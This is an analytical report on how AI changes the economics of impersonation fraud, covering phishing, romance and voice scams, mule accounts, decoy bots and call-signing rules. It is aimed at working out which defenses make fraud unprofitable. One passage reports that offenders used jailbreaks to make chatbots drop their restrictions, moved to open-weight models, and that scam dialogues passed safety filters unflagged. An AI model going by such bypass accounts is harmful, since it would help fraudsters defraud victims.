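Generic phishing can be even cheaper. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of sending an email at one cent. At that price, 1,000 generic emails cost $10 and get 39 clicks, while 1,000 AI-personalized emails cost about $40 and get 100. The 61 extra clicks cost about 50 cents each. At the middle rate in the table, a click is worth about $3.20, so personalization is worth the extra cost, particularly for a fraudster with a short list of valuable targets, such as a company's finance staff.

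Both experiments counted clicks, which are some way from payments.

### Keeping up the conversation

Impersonation fraud usually requires someone to answer the victim's questions and calm their doubts. This can take weeks in romance-investment scams, where the fraudster builds an online relationship before suggesting an investment.

Gressel and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders of this trade and concluded that 87 percent of its labor is routine conversation that AI could readily take over. They also compared AI with human operators in week-long text conversations in which participants did not know which was which. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46 percent complied with its requests, compared with 18 percent for the humans. Complying with a researcher's request is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings, but the result suggests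 that AI can build trust over time at least as well as the people it would replace.

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024), the main experiment on phone scams, tested AI agents that spoke to a victim and used a web browser to carry out the theft. The agents succeeded in 36 percent of attempts, at a cost of about 75 cents per success. For bank transfers, the success rate was 20 percent and the cost was $2.51. The researchers played the victims and went along with the scam, so they tested whether the agents could complete the steps, not whether a real person would believe them. A November 2026 test of marketplace scams put the cost at about 2.5 cents per payment.

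The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. At the 13-fold rate, the $2.51 bank transfer would cost about 1.5 cents after two years.

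For some frauds, a further fall in the price of AI now makes little difference. In the phishing estimates, an AI email costs four cents for the AI, one cent for sending and about nine cents for a minute of human work at the Russian wage, so making the AI free would cut the total by less than a third. Cheaper AI makes a bigger difference to frauds that need long conversations, where the main alternative is paying people.

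In Herley's model, cheaper conversation should also lead fraudsters to pursue people who are less likely to pay. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that the average payment to a crypto scam in 2025 was $2,764, as reported in The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. If each success brings in this much, and a worker on the Russian wage spends five hours on each person who doesn't pay, each failure costs $27. Pursuing everybody is then profitable only if at least about 1 in 100 would pay. If software does the same work for $1, about 1 in 2,800 is enough.

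That implies many more approaches to less promising people. The average payment still rose from $782 the year before, though we might expect those approaches to lower it. Fraudsters may have used AI to get more money from each victim, or they may have targeted richer people. We can't tell which from an average over all crypto scams.

Scam compounds still seem to need many workers. According to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), the compounds held trafficked workers of nearly 80 nationalities by late 2025, up from 66 early that year, and new compounds had appeared in the Middle East, West Africa and Central America. The number of nationalities doesn't show how many people work there, but the industry doesn't seem to be replacing its workers with AI.

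In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence told a US Senate committee that since about 2022, payments to romance-investment scams have dropped noticeably during the week of Chinese New Year. Burns Koven takes this as evidence that people in East and Southeast Asia are important to the scams. The drop also suggests that the scams depend on workers who take the holiday off. If software took over the conversations with victims, the drop should shrink, unless it happens because money launderers are off that week.

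### Languages and voices

There is less evidence on how AI has changed the cost of language and voice. A model that writes an email for a few cents can write it in another language at about the same cost, so a gang no longer needs fluent speakers for every country it targets. The savings are probably largest for groups that want to enter a new market, since groups that already defraud people in their own language don't need translators.

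Cloning a voice takes as little as 10 seconds of recorded speech, according to INTERPOL, which got the figure from the security company Group-IB. INTERPOL also describes kits on criminal marketplaces that combine cloned voices, video avatars and biometric data. It calls them affordable but gives no prices. The Fideuram case doesn't show how much a cloned voice raises the conversion rate, because the thieves also had convincing emails and knew which lawyer to imitate.

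### Forged identities, mule accounts and laundering

AI helps fraudsters open mule accounts under false identities more than it helps them recruit people who already have accounts. Banks and crypto exchanges that open accounts online often use a liveness check, which asks applicants to blink or turn their head on camera. The Next Web reports figures from Socure, a company that sells detection tools and so has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. According to Socure, beating these identity checks costs about $20 and takes 30 minutes, and one kind of attack with synthetic video gets past standard liveness checks about 58 percent of the time. If these figures are right, and a failed attempt takes as much money and time as a successful one, each new account requires about $34 and 52 minutes.

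This should push down the price of mule accounts, because a fraudster who can open one for $34 won't pay a recruiter much more for an equivalent. It is unclear whether the price has fallen, and the two kinds of account may not be equivalent. A bank may set low limits on a new account and watch it closely, while an account that a real person has used for years can receive a large payment without attracting attention.

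The cost of opening an account may not matter much. If a $34 account moves $5,000 before the bank closes it, the account costs less than 1 percent of the money moved. If it moves only $500, it costs about 7 percent. Fraudsters lose much more when the bank freezes the money. So cheap forgeries mainly weaken the defenses meant to stop fraudsters from opening accounts. Banks can still make cash-out expensive by finding and freezing stolen money quickly, although they may have to watch many more accounts. They can use AI for this and for identity checks. The crypto exchange Binance says AI has made its processing of identity checks up to 100 times more efficient.

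Forged identities also make it harder to tell whether deterrence is working. If the price of mule accounts falls, fraudsters may be quitting, or accounts may have become easier to open. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare the prices of accounts opened online with the prices of accounts that require a branch visit. Synthetic video doesn't help someone open an account in person, so if both prices fell, weaker demand would be the more likely reason.

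AI has had the least visible effect on laundering. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks, according to Chainalysis estimates in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Those networks have grown very fast, but the figures don't show what they charge or whether AI has lowered their costs. If the earlier stages of a fraud become almost free, mule accounts and laundering will make up most of a fraudster's costs, and defenders will have few other costs they can raise.

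### Is AI-enabled fraud 4.5 times more profitable?

In a March press release, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* then reported that investigators believe this. But the number came from a Chainalysis blog post rather than from police investigations. INTERPOL's full assessment cites the post, published in January, in a footnote. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* had already attributed the word "profitable" to the same post.

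In testimony, Burns Koven compared scam operations that pay AI vendors in cryptocurrency with those that don't. Chainalysis can see these payments, which often go to Chinese sellers on Telegram who offer face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Operations that paid AI vendors took in $3.2 million on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others. Burns Koven correctly described these amounts as revenue.

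Revenue can rise much faster than profit. If the smaller operation spent 60 percent of its revenue on wages, tools and laundering, and the larger one spent 90 percent, their profits would be $288,000 and $320,000, a difference of 11 percent. If AI instead replaced most of the larger operation's staff, its profit could be far more than 4.5 times the smaller one's. Chainalysis doesn't report costs, so we can't tell how much their profits actually differ.

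A bigger problem is that large gangs may be more likely to buy AI. In the testimony, the same kind of comparison shows that scams using phishing kits, which are ready-made sets of fake websites and messages, were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A kit is unlikely to multiply anyone's takings by 688. It's more likely that larger operations tend to buy kits and tiny ones don't, and the same could be true of AI.

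Competition is another reason to doubt that buying these tools multiplies profits by 4.5. Sellers advertise them openly, so if the tools were that profitable, other scammers should buy them until the advantage disappeared. A lasting gap would suggest that the buyers have something else that is harder to get, such as staff, experience or a reliable launderer.

The measured gap could also be too small. Many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, as Burns Koven points out, so Chainalysis counts them among the operations without a link to AI. If AI does raise revenue, counting them there narrows the gap.

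The AI-linked operations also received an average of 35.1 payments a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, and their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518. Both figures are about nine times as high, which suggests the AI-linked operations received many more payments of roughly the same size. Software that lets each worker handle more victims would have this effect, but so would more workers. Chainalysis could learn more by following individual operations before and after their first payment to an AI vendor and comparing them with operations that had been growing at the same rate.

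### What fraudsters tell each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what offenders say about AI. They collected 97,895 cybercrime forum threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They selected the threads by keyword, and many have little to do with AI because the keywords included "model" and "prompt". They analyzed about 3,200 of the threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

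The researchers found much interest in AI but little disruption. People had mostly adopted it for schemes that were already automated and earned little per unit, such as websites full of filler text that collect advertising money, social media bots, mass-produced e-books and some romance scams. Many of these earned only a few hundred dollars a week and still took tedious copying and editing. Forum members' discussion of cloned voices and faked video in commercial fraud was mostly about news reports. Members had more practical experience with these tools in romance scams. One user claimed to answer victims in a cloned voice in real time and, in rare cases, to take video calls with a faked face.

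Forum posts also suggest that AI developers' safeguards work to some extent. At first, members successfully used jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes, but these were slower and less capable, and they needed powerful hardware. Models sold specifically for crime also disappointed members. People who appeared to be the developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

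Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to keep novices from working at scale, even though a motivated attacker can get around them. They also cite as evidence forum members who sold fake nude images of real people for about a dollar each. Few customers would pay for something any chatbot would make for them. The researchers suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well safeguards work.

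Safeguards probably do less to stop impersonation. A romance scammer's messages look like ordinary friendly conversation, and when Gressel and colleagues ran such dialogues through popular safety filters, the filters flagged none of them. A scammer who only needs AI to write these messages may never need a jailbreak.

Saturation also limits fraudsters' earnings. As more people automated the same schemes, each website or conversation earned less, so members produced even more of them. Romance scammers complained that people had grown suspicious of anyone who sounded automated, and that some potential victims now preferred AI companions. The scammers also competed with agencies that manage performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. One member advised another to instead advertise a real woman who answers her own messages, at a higher price. Hughes and colleagues think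 that some schemes could become unprofitable or support only a few operators.

Herley and Florêncio predicted a similar outcome for phishing, where better tools attract more fraudsters, who then compete for the same victims. AI could make fraud much cheaper and increase the number of attempts without making the average forum member any richer. People who earn that little should be fairly easy to deter, since a small extra cost could make them quit.

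The forum study and the Chainalysis figures can both be right, because they describe different offenders. Anyone can join the forums, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out closed groups and larger gangs. The AI buyers that Chainalysis identified take in millions. A scam compound can pay a specialist to set up AI tools, spread the cost over thousands of victims, and keep the results secret. Someone on a forum has to set up and run the tools alone to earn a few hundred dollars a week.

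Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming fraud elsewhere, somebody would already be selling the tools on the forums. They found only trivial products, and no market for AI services that automate cash-out. Their argument is reasonable for small-time offenders but weaker for compounds, which can buy what they need from vendors on Telegram. The data are also a year old, and AI has become much cheaper and more capable since. If AI has started to help unskilled fraudsters, sellers on the forums should now be selling AI that runs the whole conversation.

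## How far must profits fall before a fraud stops paying?

How far revenue must fall before a fraud stops paying depends mainly on the fraudster's margin. If a fraud barely covers its callers' wages, a small drop in revenue is enough, while one that spends almost nothing on calls can lose most of its revenue and still be worth doing. AI can turn a narrow margin into a wide one by making it cheap to contact victims.

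### Profit per person contacted

A fraudster's average profit per person contacted is

profit = q × s × (V − L − M) − c − x

where

- q is the conversion rate;
- s is the share of agreed payments that get through because no bank stops or recalls them;
- V is the payment, L is the launderer's fee and M is the cost of the mule account, all per completed payment;
- c is the cost of contacting one person, including any conversation that follows;
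- x is the expected punishment per contact, or Becker's p × f with p as the chance that one contact leads to a conviction.

Let T = q × s × (V − L − M), the fraudster's takings per contact. The fraud breaks even when

T = c + x

If takings start above that level, they must fall by a fraction 1 − (c + x) / T before the profit is gone. The cost c should include the offender's own time, valued at what the offender could earn elsewhere.

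### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 1 person in 500 agrees to pay $2,000, that 60 percent of these payments get through, and that launderers keep 30 percent. Leave out the cost of mule accounts and the risk of punishment for now. Each completed payment leaves the fraudster $1,400, so takings per contact are

0.002 × 0.6 × $1,400 = $1.68

A human caller costs $1.50 per contact, which pays for about 16 minutes at the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used. An AI caller costs $0.10, and text can be much cheaper. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 paper, puts the cost of generating a tailored phishing email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents.

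| | Human caller | AI caller |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per contact | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Profit per contact | $0.18 | $1.58 |
| Fall in takings that ends the profit | 11% | 94% |
| Share of payments banks must stop to end the profit (now 40%) | 46% | 96% |
| Launderers' fee that ends the profit (now 30%) | 37.5% | 96% |
| Conversion rate that ends the profit (now 1 in 500) | 1 in 560 | 1 in 8,400 |

Each of the last three rows changes only one part of the example. Raising the share of payments the bank stops from 40 to 46 percent makes the fraud unprofitable for the human caller but would have little effect on the AI caller.

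Several defenses together do better, because their effects multiply. If warnings halve the conversion rate, banks halve the share of payments that get through, and transfer limits halve the typical payment, victims' losses fall from $2.40 per contact to $0.30, or by 88 percent. But the AI caller still takes in $0.21 per contact, about twice its costs, so this fraudster has no reason to stop. If the fraudster responds by calling eight times as many people, total losses return to their original level.

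The person running the AI would probably quit a little before profits reached zero, since the $0.10 cost leaves out their own time. This makes little difference here, because someone who could earn $50 a day in another job would need about 450 contacts a day at the reduced profit of $0.11 each, which is not many for software. Competition from new entrants could matter more, because it may already have pushed the margin well below the one in the example.

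The human caller would also have a wide margin if the typical payment were $20,000, and would still profit after any cut in takings smaller than 91 percent. AI gives small frauds similarly wide margins, which only large ones used to have.

### Costs per attempt and costs per success

In the example, a fraudster contacts about 833 people for each completed payment. Contacting them with human callers costs $1,250, which leaves a profit of $150 from the $1,400. Using AI cuts the cost to $83 and raises the profit to $1,317.

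Mule accounts add another cost. If each account handles one completed payment before the bank closes it, the human caller's profit disappears when an account costs $150, and the AI caller's when it costs about $1,317. If the bank also closes an account whenever it stops a payment, the AI caller needs more accounts per completed payment, and its break-even price per account falls to $790.

Wasting a caller's time costs a fraudster much less if the caller is an AI. Ten wasted minutes cost about 91 cents with a human caller at the Russian wage, but about 6 cents with an AI caller if AI is 15 times cheaper, as in the example. Having an account closed costs the fraudster the same whether a human or an AI made the call. Cheaper calls therefore reduce the costs that defenders can impose on each attempt, but not the costs they impose on each success.

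Cheaper calls can also reduce the expected punishment per call, because an offender can make more of them. Suppose an offender has a 1 percent chance each year of a punishment worth $50,000, an expected cost of $500. That is 4 cents a call over 12,500 human calls a year, but a twentieth of a cent over a million AI calls. If the risk of conviction instead grows with the number of victims, making more calls also raises the expected punishment. One conviction for every 333 completed frauds would then eliminate the human caller's profit, and one for every 38 would eliminate the AI caller's.

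*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) explains why the bank accounts used to cash out don't get cheaper as an operation grows. Both authors work at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company, and they write mainly about fraud against such platforms. Scripts and fake customer accounts cost less per unit at larger scale. But each mule has to be recruited separately and each bank account has to pass its own identity check, so the unit cost stays flat or rises with demand. He and Loh conclude that an organized group cannot operate at large scale, keep costs low and spread its cash-out across many accounts at the same time. Most groups save money by sending many payments to a few accounts, which makes those accounts easier to find.

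They tested this on past incidents at the company. In a case of promotion abuse, a crude warning sign was right only 16 percent of the time when applied to individual customers. When they instead looked for merchants where that sign was unusually common, more than 91 percent of the customers they flagged were fraudsters. They acknowledge that the argument weakens where criminals can cash out through lax cryptocurrency services. Forged identities could also weaken it if software can open accounts in bulk.

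Accounts appear to be too cheap for price alone to stop an AI caller. Group-IB found a seller offering verified accounts at European fintech companies for $140 to $700. The Australian Federal Police say mules in Australia get A$200 to A$500 for the use of an account, and sometimes about 10 percent of the money as well. The Free Press Journal's *Cyber Fraud* reports that, according to police in the Indian city of Indore, savings accounts sold for 15,000 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly $200. A human caller who used up one account per payment would lose money at most of these prices, while an AI caller could afford any of them. Only the current accounts sold in Indore, at 100,000 to 150,000 rupees, come near $1,317.

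Real accounts also last much longer than one payment. Police in Nagpur found that more than a billion rupees had passed through 104 rented accounts, according to The Hitavada's *Mule account racket Rs 100 crore trail leads to global online fraud* (2026). That is roughly $100,000 per account, or 50 payments of $2,000. An account that handles 50 payments would have to cost about $66,000 before the AI caller stopped making money. Banks can reduce fraud profits far more by closing accounts sooner than by making them harder to open.

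### Limits on volume

A profitable fraud can't grow forever, because it needs both victims and accounts to receive their money. Suppose a gang can get 50 accounts a month and each handles five payments. The gang can then collect 250 payments a month, which takes about 208,000 contacts. If it persuades people to make more payments than that, it has no accounts to receive them.

If the gang can then get only 25 accounts, it collects 125 payments and needs half as many calls. Losses and attempts both fall by half, but each remaining call earns as much as before. This is incapacitation rather than deterrence, because the gang would use new accounts as soon as it got them.

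Blocking calls has a weaker effect on this gang. If telecom firms block half its calls, it can dial twice as many numbers. Even at the full 10 cents for each blocked call, the extra cost is about $21,000 a month, or 6 percent of its $329,000 profit. The gang still collects its 250 payments, so victims lose as much as before. Blocking would reduce their losses only if the gang ran short of people to call, numbers to call from, or callers.

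The supply of mule accounts is limited but large. Almost half of young adults in Ireland have heard from someone who wanted to use their account, according to *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (The Irish Times, 2026). *Fraudsters shift to India-based mule accounts to move stolen money* (ANI, 2026) reports that Indian authorities have identified 2.7 million mule accounts. Authorities could shrink the supply by stopping mules from selling access again. The Singapore Police Force (2025), for example, announced plans to restrict mules' use of banking, phone and digital identity services.

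An older case shows that a fraud can need many mules when each moves little money. *Leader of vast money mule operation that laundered cybercriminal proceeds pleads guilty* (Reddick, 2026) describes a group that recruited more than 15,000 people through fake job advertisements between 2007 and 2014 and laundered at least $10 million from 750 hacked bank accounts. If the total was close to that minimum, each mule moved about $670 on average, less than a hundredth of what passed through each account in Nagpur.

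Persuadable victims can also run out. Suppose they leave the pool once they have paid and nobody replaces them. The human caller in the example stops when the conversion rate falls to 1 in 560, after defrauding about 11 percent of the pool. The AI caller continues until it has defrauded 94 percent. So AI can defraud many more people in the same population, even if it persuades nobody a human caller couldn't. Rival gangs would drain the pool faster, while newly lonely, indebted or bereaved people would refill it.

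Attempts can even increase when defenses improve. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models an attacker and a defender racing to find the same flaw in an AI system. If the defender gets faster, an attacker who still expects a profit may search harder to keep up. With the paper's illustrative values for the other parameters, raising the defender's speed from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's effort from 0.75 to 1 but reduces the chance of a successful attack from 75 to 50 percent. At a speed of 4 the attacker gives up, though reaching that speed may cost the defender more than it saves.

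### Can decoys make fraud unprofitable?

AI can now act as the decoy targets that Herley proposed. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models interactions between AI scammers and AI decoys that adapt to each other.

In the model, a scammer starts a conversation without knowing whether the other side is a victim or a decoy. The scammer builds trust, tells a false story, asks for money and finally reveals a mule account. Each turn gives the scammer a green, yellow or red clue. Real victims produce green clues 70 percent of the time and red ones 5 percent of the time, compared with 20 and 30 percent for decoys.

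The scammer uses Bayes' rule to update the estimated chance that the target is real. If 30 percent of targets are decoys, the scammer starts at 70 percent. One green clue raises this to 89 percent, and one red clue lowers it to 28 percent. The scammer then decides whether to press on, test the target or break off, while the decoy tries to seem real for long enough to learn the account details. The payoffs are in arbitrary units:

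| Event | Scammer | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn with a decoy | −5 | +3 |
| Each turn with a real victim | 0 | 0 |
| A victim pays | +100 | 0 |
| The scammer breaks off | −20 | 0 |
| A decoy obtains account details | 0 | +150 |

Satyam and colleagues computed strategies for both sides such that neither could do better by changing only its own, then simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting. They calibrated the model partly to an earlier field trial, which had recorded more than 2,600 engagements between AI decoys and real scammers. They chose the −5 and the −20 to fit the trial roughly. In the trial, decoys obtained account details in 31.7 percent of the conversations that had developed far enough, after 10.3 turns on average. The model's figures are 22.9 percent of all decoy conversations and 9.9 turns. The researchers also used the trial's figure for the chance that a contact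 leads to a conversation, but they assumed the probabilities of the clues and most of the other numbers.

Scammers' average earnings fall as the share of decoys grows, and turn negative when decoys make up between 55 and 60 percent of contacts. When 30 percent of contacts are decoys, a scammer gains about 53 from the average real victim and loses about 32 to the average decoy. If those amounts stayed fixed, the scammer would break even at 62 percent decoys, just above that range.

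Decoys do little to protect a real person once a scammer reaches them. At most decoy levels, scammers get money from about half of the real victims, and this rate drops only when decoys are very common. If half of the people a scammer talks to are decoys, the scammer can find as many victims as before by holding twice as many conversations. Decoys therefore protect the public only if scammers are short of time, lose accounts, or give up.

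The break-even share depends heavily on two assumed costs. One is the penalty of 20 for breaking off a conversation. Without it, a scammer could leave every conversation immediately and lose nothing, so one who played well would never lose money on average, however many decoys there were. The penalty can reasonably represent the cost of finding and contacting another target, but AI has greatly reduced that cost.

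The other is the cost of each turn with a decoy. When Satyam and colleagues cut that cost to an eighth, scammers' average earnings rose from 29 to 40 and they stopped breaking off conversations. A conversation with a decoy then cost them at most about 8, while the average real victim was worth about 60. On those figures, scammers would break even only when around 90 percent of contacts were decoys. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) presents decoys that make an AI scammer waste computation, but it doesn't show how much money this costs the scammer or whether it prevents fraud.

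However, the model assumes that time spent with a real victim costs the scammer nothing, when in practice it costs about as much as time spent with a decoy. Including that cost would lower the break-even share.

A scammer in the model loses nothing within a conversation by revealing a mule account to a decoy. When the researchers made decoys more convincing, the share of decoys that obtained account details rose from 23 to 52 percent, but scammers' average earnings also rose by about a third. Lost accounts matter only in a separate set of simulations, where each scammer starts with 50 accounts and can't replace them. All 16 of these runs ended because the scammer ran out of accounts.

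Those runs also show that a shortage of accounts can cancel the advantage of cheaper conversation. Cutting the cost per turn to an eighth raised earnings per conversation by 37 percent, but the scammer stayed longer with decoys and lost accounts sooner, so total earnings before the accounts ran out were about the same. Spreading the decoys over eight times as many contacts let the scammer earn about seven times as much in total. These are single runs, and campaigns with identical starting settings lasted anywhere from 681 to 1,077 conversations, so only the large differences are meaningful.

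### Could decoys become common enough?

Decoys are nowhere near a majority of the people scammers contact. Commonwealth Bank in Australia runs one of the larger decoy programs, which has had more than 350,000 interactions with scammers since it began in 2025 (Commonwealth Bank, *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention*, 2026). The Australian communications regulator, ACMA (2026), reports that telecom firms blocked over 109 million scam calls and 45 million scam texts from January to March 2026. The bank's interactions over more than a year equal about 0.2 percent of the calls and texts blocked in that quarter, and the number that got through is unknown.

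But decoys may not need to be a majority of the numbers a scammer calls. Satyam and colleagues treat everyone who isn't a decoy as a potential victim, and about half of those pay. Most real people hang up. If 1 real person in 50 stays on the line and decoys always do, 27 decoys per 1,000 numbers would make up 58 percent of the scammer's conversations, and about 150 per 1,000 would make up 90 percent.

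Defenders can add decoys by giving them their own phone numbers. Apate.ai, which supplies Commonwealth Bank's bots, operates a network of dedicated numbers with telecom firms, according to CommBank (2025). Diverting suspected scam calls is a more promising way to reach a high share of decoys, since telecom firms already identify millions of these calls. TPG Telecom, an Australian operator, has sent more than 280,000 calls to Apate.ai's bots instead of blocking them, according to *Apate.ai use case* (2025), a case study by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association.

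The bots kept some callers talking for up to 54 minutes and wasted more than 100 days of scammers' time in total. The average was only about half a minute per call, so most callers must have hung up very quickly. At the Russian wage, 100 days of round-the-clock work costs about $13,000. If AI made the calls, the wasted time would cost scammers even less.

Decoys could hurt scammers more by collecting their account details than by wasting their time. In the worked example of the AI caller, if each mule account costs $300 and handles one payment, the profit disappears when decoys get 3.4 further accounts closed for every payment the fraudster completes, or about 4 per 1,000 people contacted. If 23 percent of decoys succeed, as in the model, that takes about 18 decoys per 1,000 contacts. This works only if banks close each account before it receives any money and the fraudster keeps using bank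 accounts. Someone who asks for cryptocurrency can create a new receiving address for free, so defenders would have to impose the cost later, when the fraudster tries to exchange the cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

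## Does blocking calls and messages change what fraudsters do?

Blocking clearly changes how fraudsters reach people, but there is much less evidence that it makes them give up. When Singapore's phone companies began blocking calls from abroad that showed a false local number, callers almost stopped faking local numbers, but total recorded scam cases did not fall until 2025. In the United States, a rule against false numbers led many callers to get real ones.

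### How much filtering could spammers absorb?

Researchers have measured the economics of email spam more directly than those of calls or texts. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals controlled remotely. Storm's computers collected their instructions through intermediary machines. The researchers ran eight of these machines and changed the web links in the instructions that passed through, so that spam Storm would have sent anyway led to harmless copies of the advertised sites, including an online pharmacy. They counted each visit to the pharmacy's purchase page as a sale.

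Over 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million of these pharmacy emails. They brought about 10,500 visitors and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.5 million emails. The orders would have come to $2,732, of which a spammer working on commission might keep half. Sending that many emails through a commercial spam service would have cost more than $25,000, so a spammer using one would have lost money unless the price fell to about a twentieth of that.

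Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves. They estimated that spam from the whole botnet could bring in $3.5 million a year, or $1.75 million after the pharmacy took its half. They guessed that running Storm cost about as much as two or three good programmers. Assuming that came to $300,000 a year, the owners could lose 83 percent of their income before the business became unprofitable. All of this is based on 28 sales, and the researchers warn against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns.

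A filter that improves from stopping 99 percent of spam to stopping 99.9 percent cuts what gets through by 90 percent. A sender with an 83 percent margin would then lose money, unless it could send far more. Spammers had already responded to blocklists of known sending machines by using botnets, and to filters that looked for repeated text by varying each message and sending more. The Storm botnet kept sending during the study even though 81 percent of its machines that reported deliveries appeared on one blocklist. Those not already listed were typically added within an hour and a half of starting to send.

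Filtering probably made spam unprofitable for anyone who paid the market price to send it, but a skilled group with its own botnet could continue. Impersonation fraud can stay profitable under heavier filtering than spam can, because one victim brings in far more than a $100 spam order.

### Signed calls in the United States

Phone fraudsters can display a false number, such as a bank's, because the phone network was built without any check on the number a caller claims. Under a standard called STIR/SHAKEN, the American phone company that puts a call onto the network now attaches a digital signature containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and confirms their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but not whether they have that right, and a C means it knows neither. The receiving company checks the signature and can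 use it to help decide whether to block the call or label it suspicious. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, required them to adopt the standard by June 2021, with exceptions for smaller companies.

*Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) provides the best evidence on what happened next. The researchers analyzed 10 million calls to a network of decoy phone numbers between April 2019 and May 2024. Almost every call to such numbers is unwanted, and better filters don't distort the count. The volume of robocalls (automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice) fell by between 25 and 50 percent. The researchers could not attribute the fall to any single cause.

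Meanwhile, the remaining callers learned to get their calls signed. About 60 percent of unwanted calls were signed in November 2021 and about 80 percent in May 2024, and around half of those received in 2024 had an A. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, cites an industry estimate that 89.4 percent of calls from the ten providers generating the most robocalls had an A. A fraudster who rents a real number from a careless phone company can get an A without anyone faking anything, because the signature verifies only the number, not whether the caller is honest.

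Signatures also get lost on the way because older phone circuits can't carry them. According to *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), companies signed nearly 70 percent of outgoing internet calls, but only 15 to 24 percent of calls arrived with a valid signature. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, finds that the seven largest American carriers sign about 85 percent of the calls they exchange with other carriers, while smaller ones sign around 20 percent.

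The fall in robocalls did not last. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues report in *Robocalls* (2026) that Americans received an average of 2.56 billion a month in 2025, the most in six years. The table combines their figures with complaint counts from the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025).

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| FCC complaints about misleading caller ID | 57,075 (2021) | 29,180 (2024) |
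| FCC complaints about automated calls and junk faxes | 46,189 (2021) | 33,137 (2024) |
| Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission | 1.1 million (2024) | 1.6 million (2025) |
| Median reported loss to phone fraud | $1,400 (2022) | $1,835 (2025) |
| All losses reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion (2024) | $20.9 billion (2025) |

Complaints about misleading caller ID fell by almost half, while complaints about automated calls and faxes fell by 28 percent. In 2024, caller ID complaints kept falling but complaints about automated calls rose. People can't always tell that a number is false, and the FCC may count one complaint under several headings. But we would expect this pattern if callers were replacing false numbers with real ones.

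The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, stresses that robocall complaints remain far below their 2017 peak. It credits its lawsuits against internet phone companies and makers of dialing software. That explanation is plausible for the long decline, but the latest increase, which the agency describes as a tick upward, was over 40 percent.

Americans still reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025. Text and email each produced more fraud reports than calls did. Some fraudsters may have switched to those channels, or fraud there may have grown for unrelated reasons. Total losses rose. Call signing may have kept them from rising faster, but the figures provide no evidence that it reduced fraud overall.

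### Shutting down robocall campaigns

Phone companies could instead block numbers that people have complained about, but callers change numbers too quickly. Prasad and colleagues found that a blocklist built from consumer complaints would have stopped at most 21 percent of the calls to one decoy network and 12 percent of those to another.

Going after the companies that carry the calls looks far more effective at first. In Project Point of No Entry, the FTC took 31 enforcement actions against gateway providers, which bring foreign calls into the American network. Of the 1,925 campaigns in the decoy data that matched calls in these cases, only eight, or less than 1 percent, were still running in 2024.

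However, the researchers define a campaign as a set of calls that play the same recording, so the same people count as a new campaign if they record a new message. Many campaigns may also be short even without enforcement, since over half of the callback numbers given in robocalls were in use for less than a day. A fair test would compare the campaigns that agencies targeted with similar ones that no agency had targeted. Some callers also prepare for enforcement. One campaign, which threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes, spread its calls over ten phone companies, so losing one would have had little effect.

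The enforcement was also slow and narrow. It covered campaigns responsible for 5.5 percent of the robocalls, and investigations came an average of 387 days after the decoys recorded the first call. If a shutdown costs a caller one month's profit, a shutdown every 13 months takes about 8 percent of the caller's earnings, which is a tolerable business expense. A shutdown every two months takes half.

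Faster action might be possible because a few companies carry most of the illegal traffic. The FCC cites an analysis by the conferencing company ZipDX in which 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of illegal calls. The regulator's database lists almost 11,000 providers. The FCC proposes that every phone company investigate the companies it accepts calls from and cut off the bad ones. This could raise costs for many illegal callers at once, if the companies that are cut off can't return under new names.

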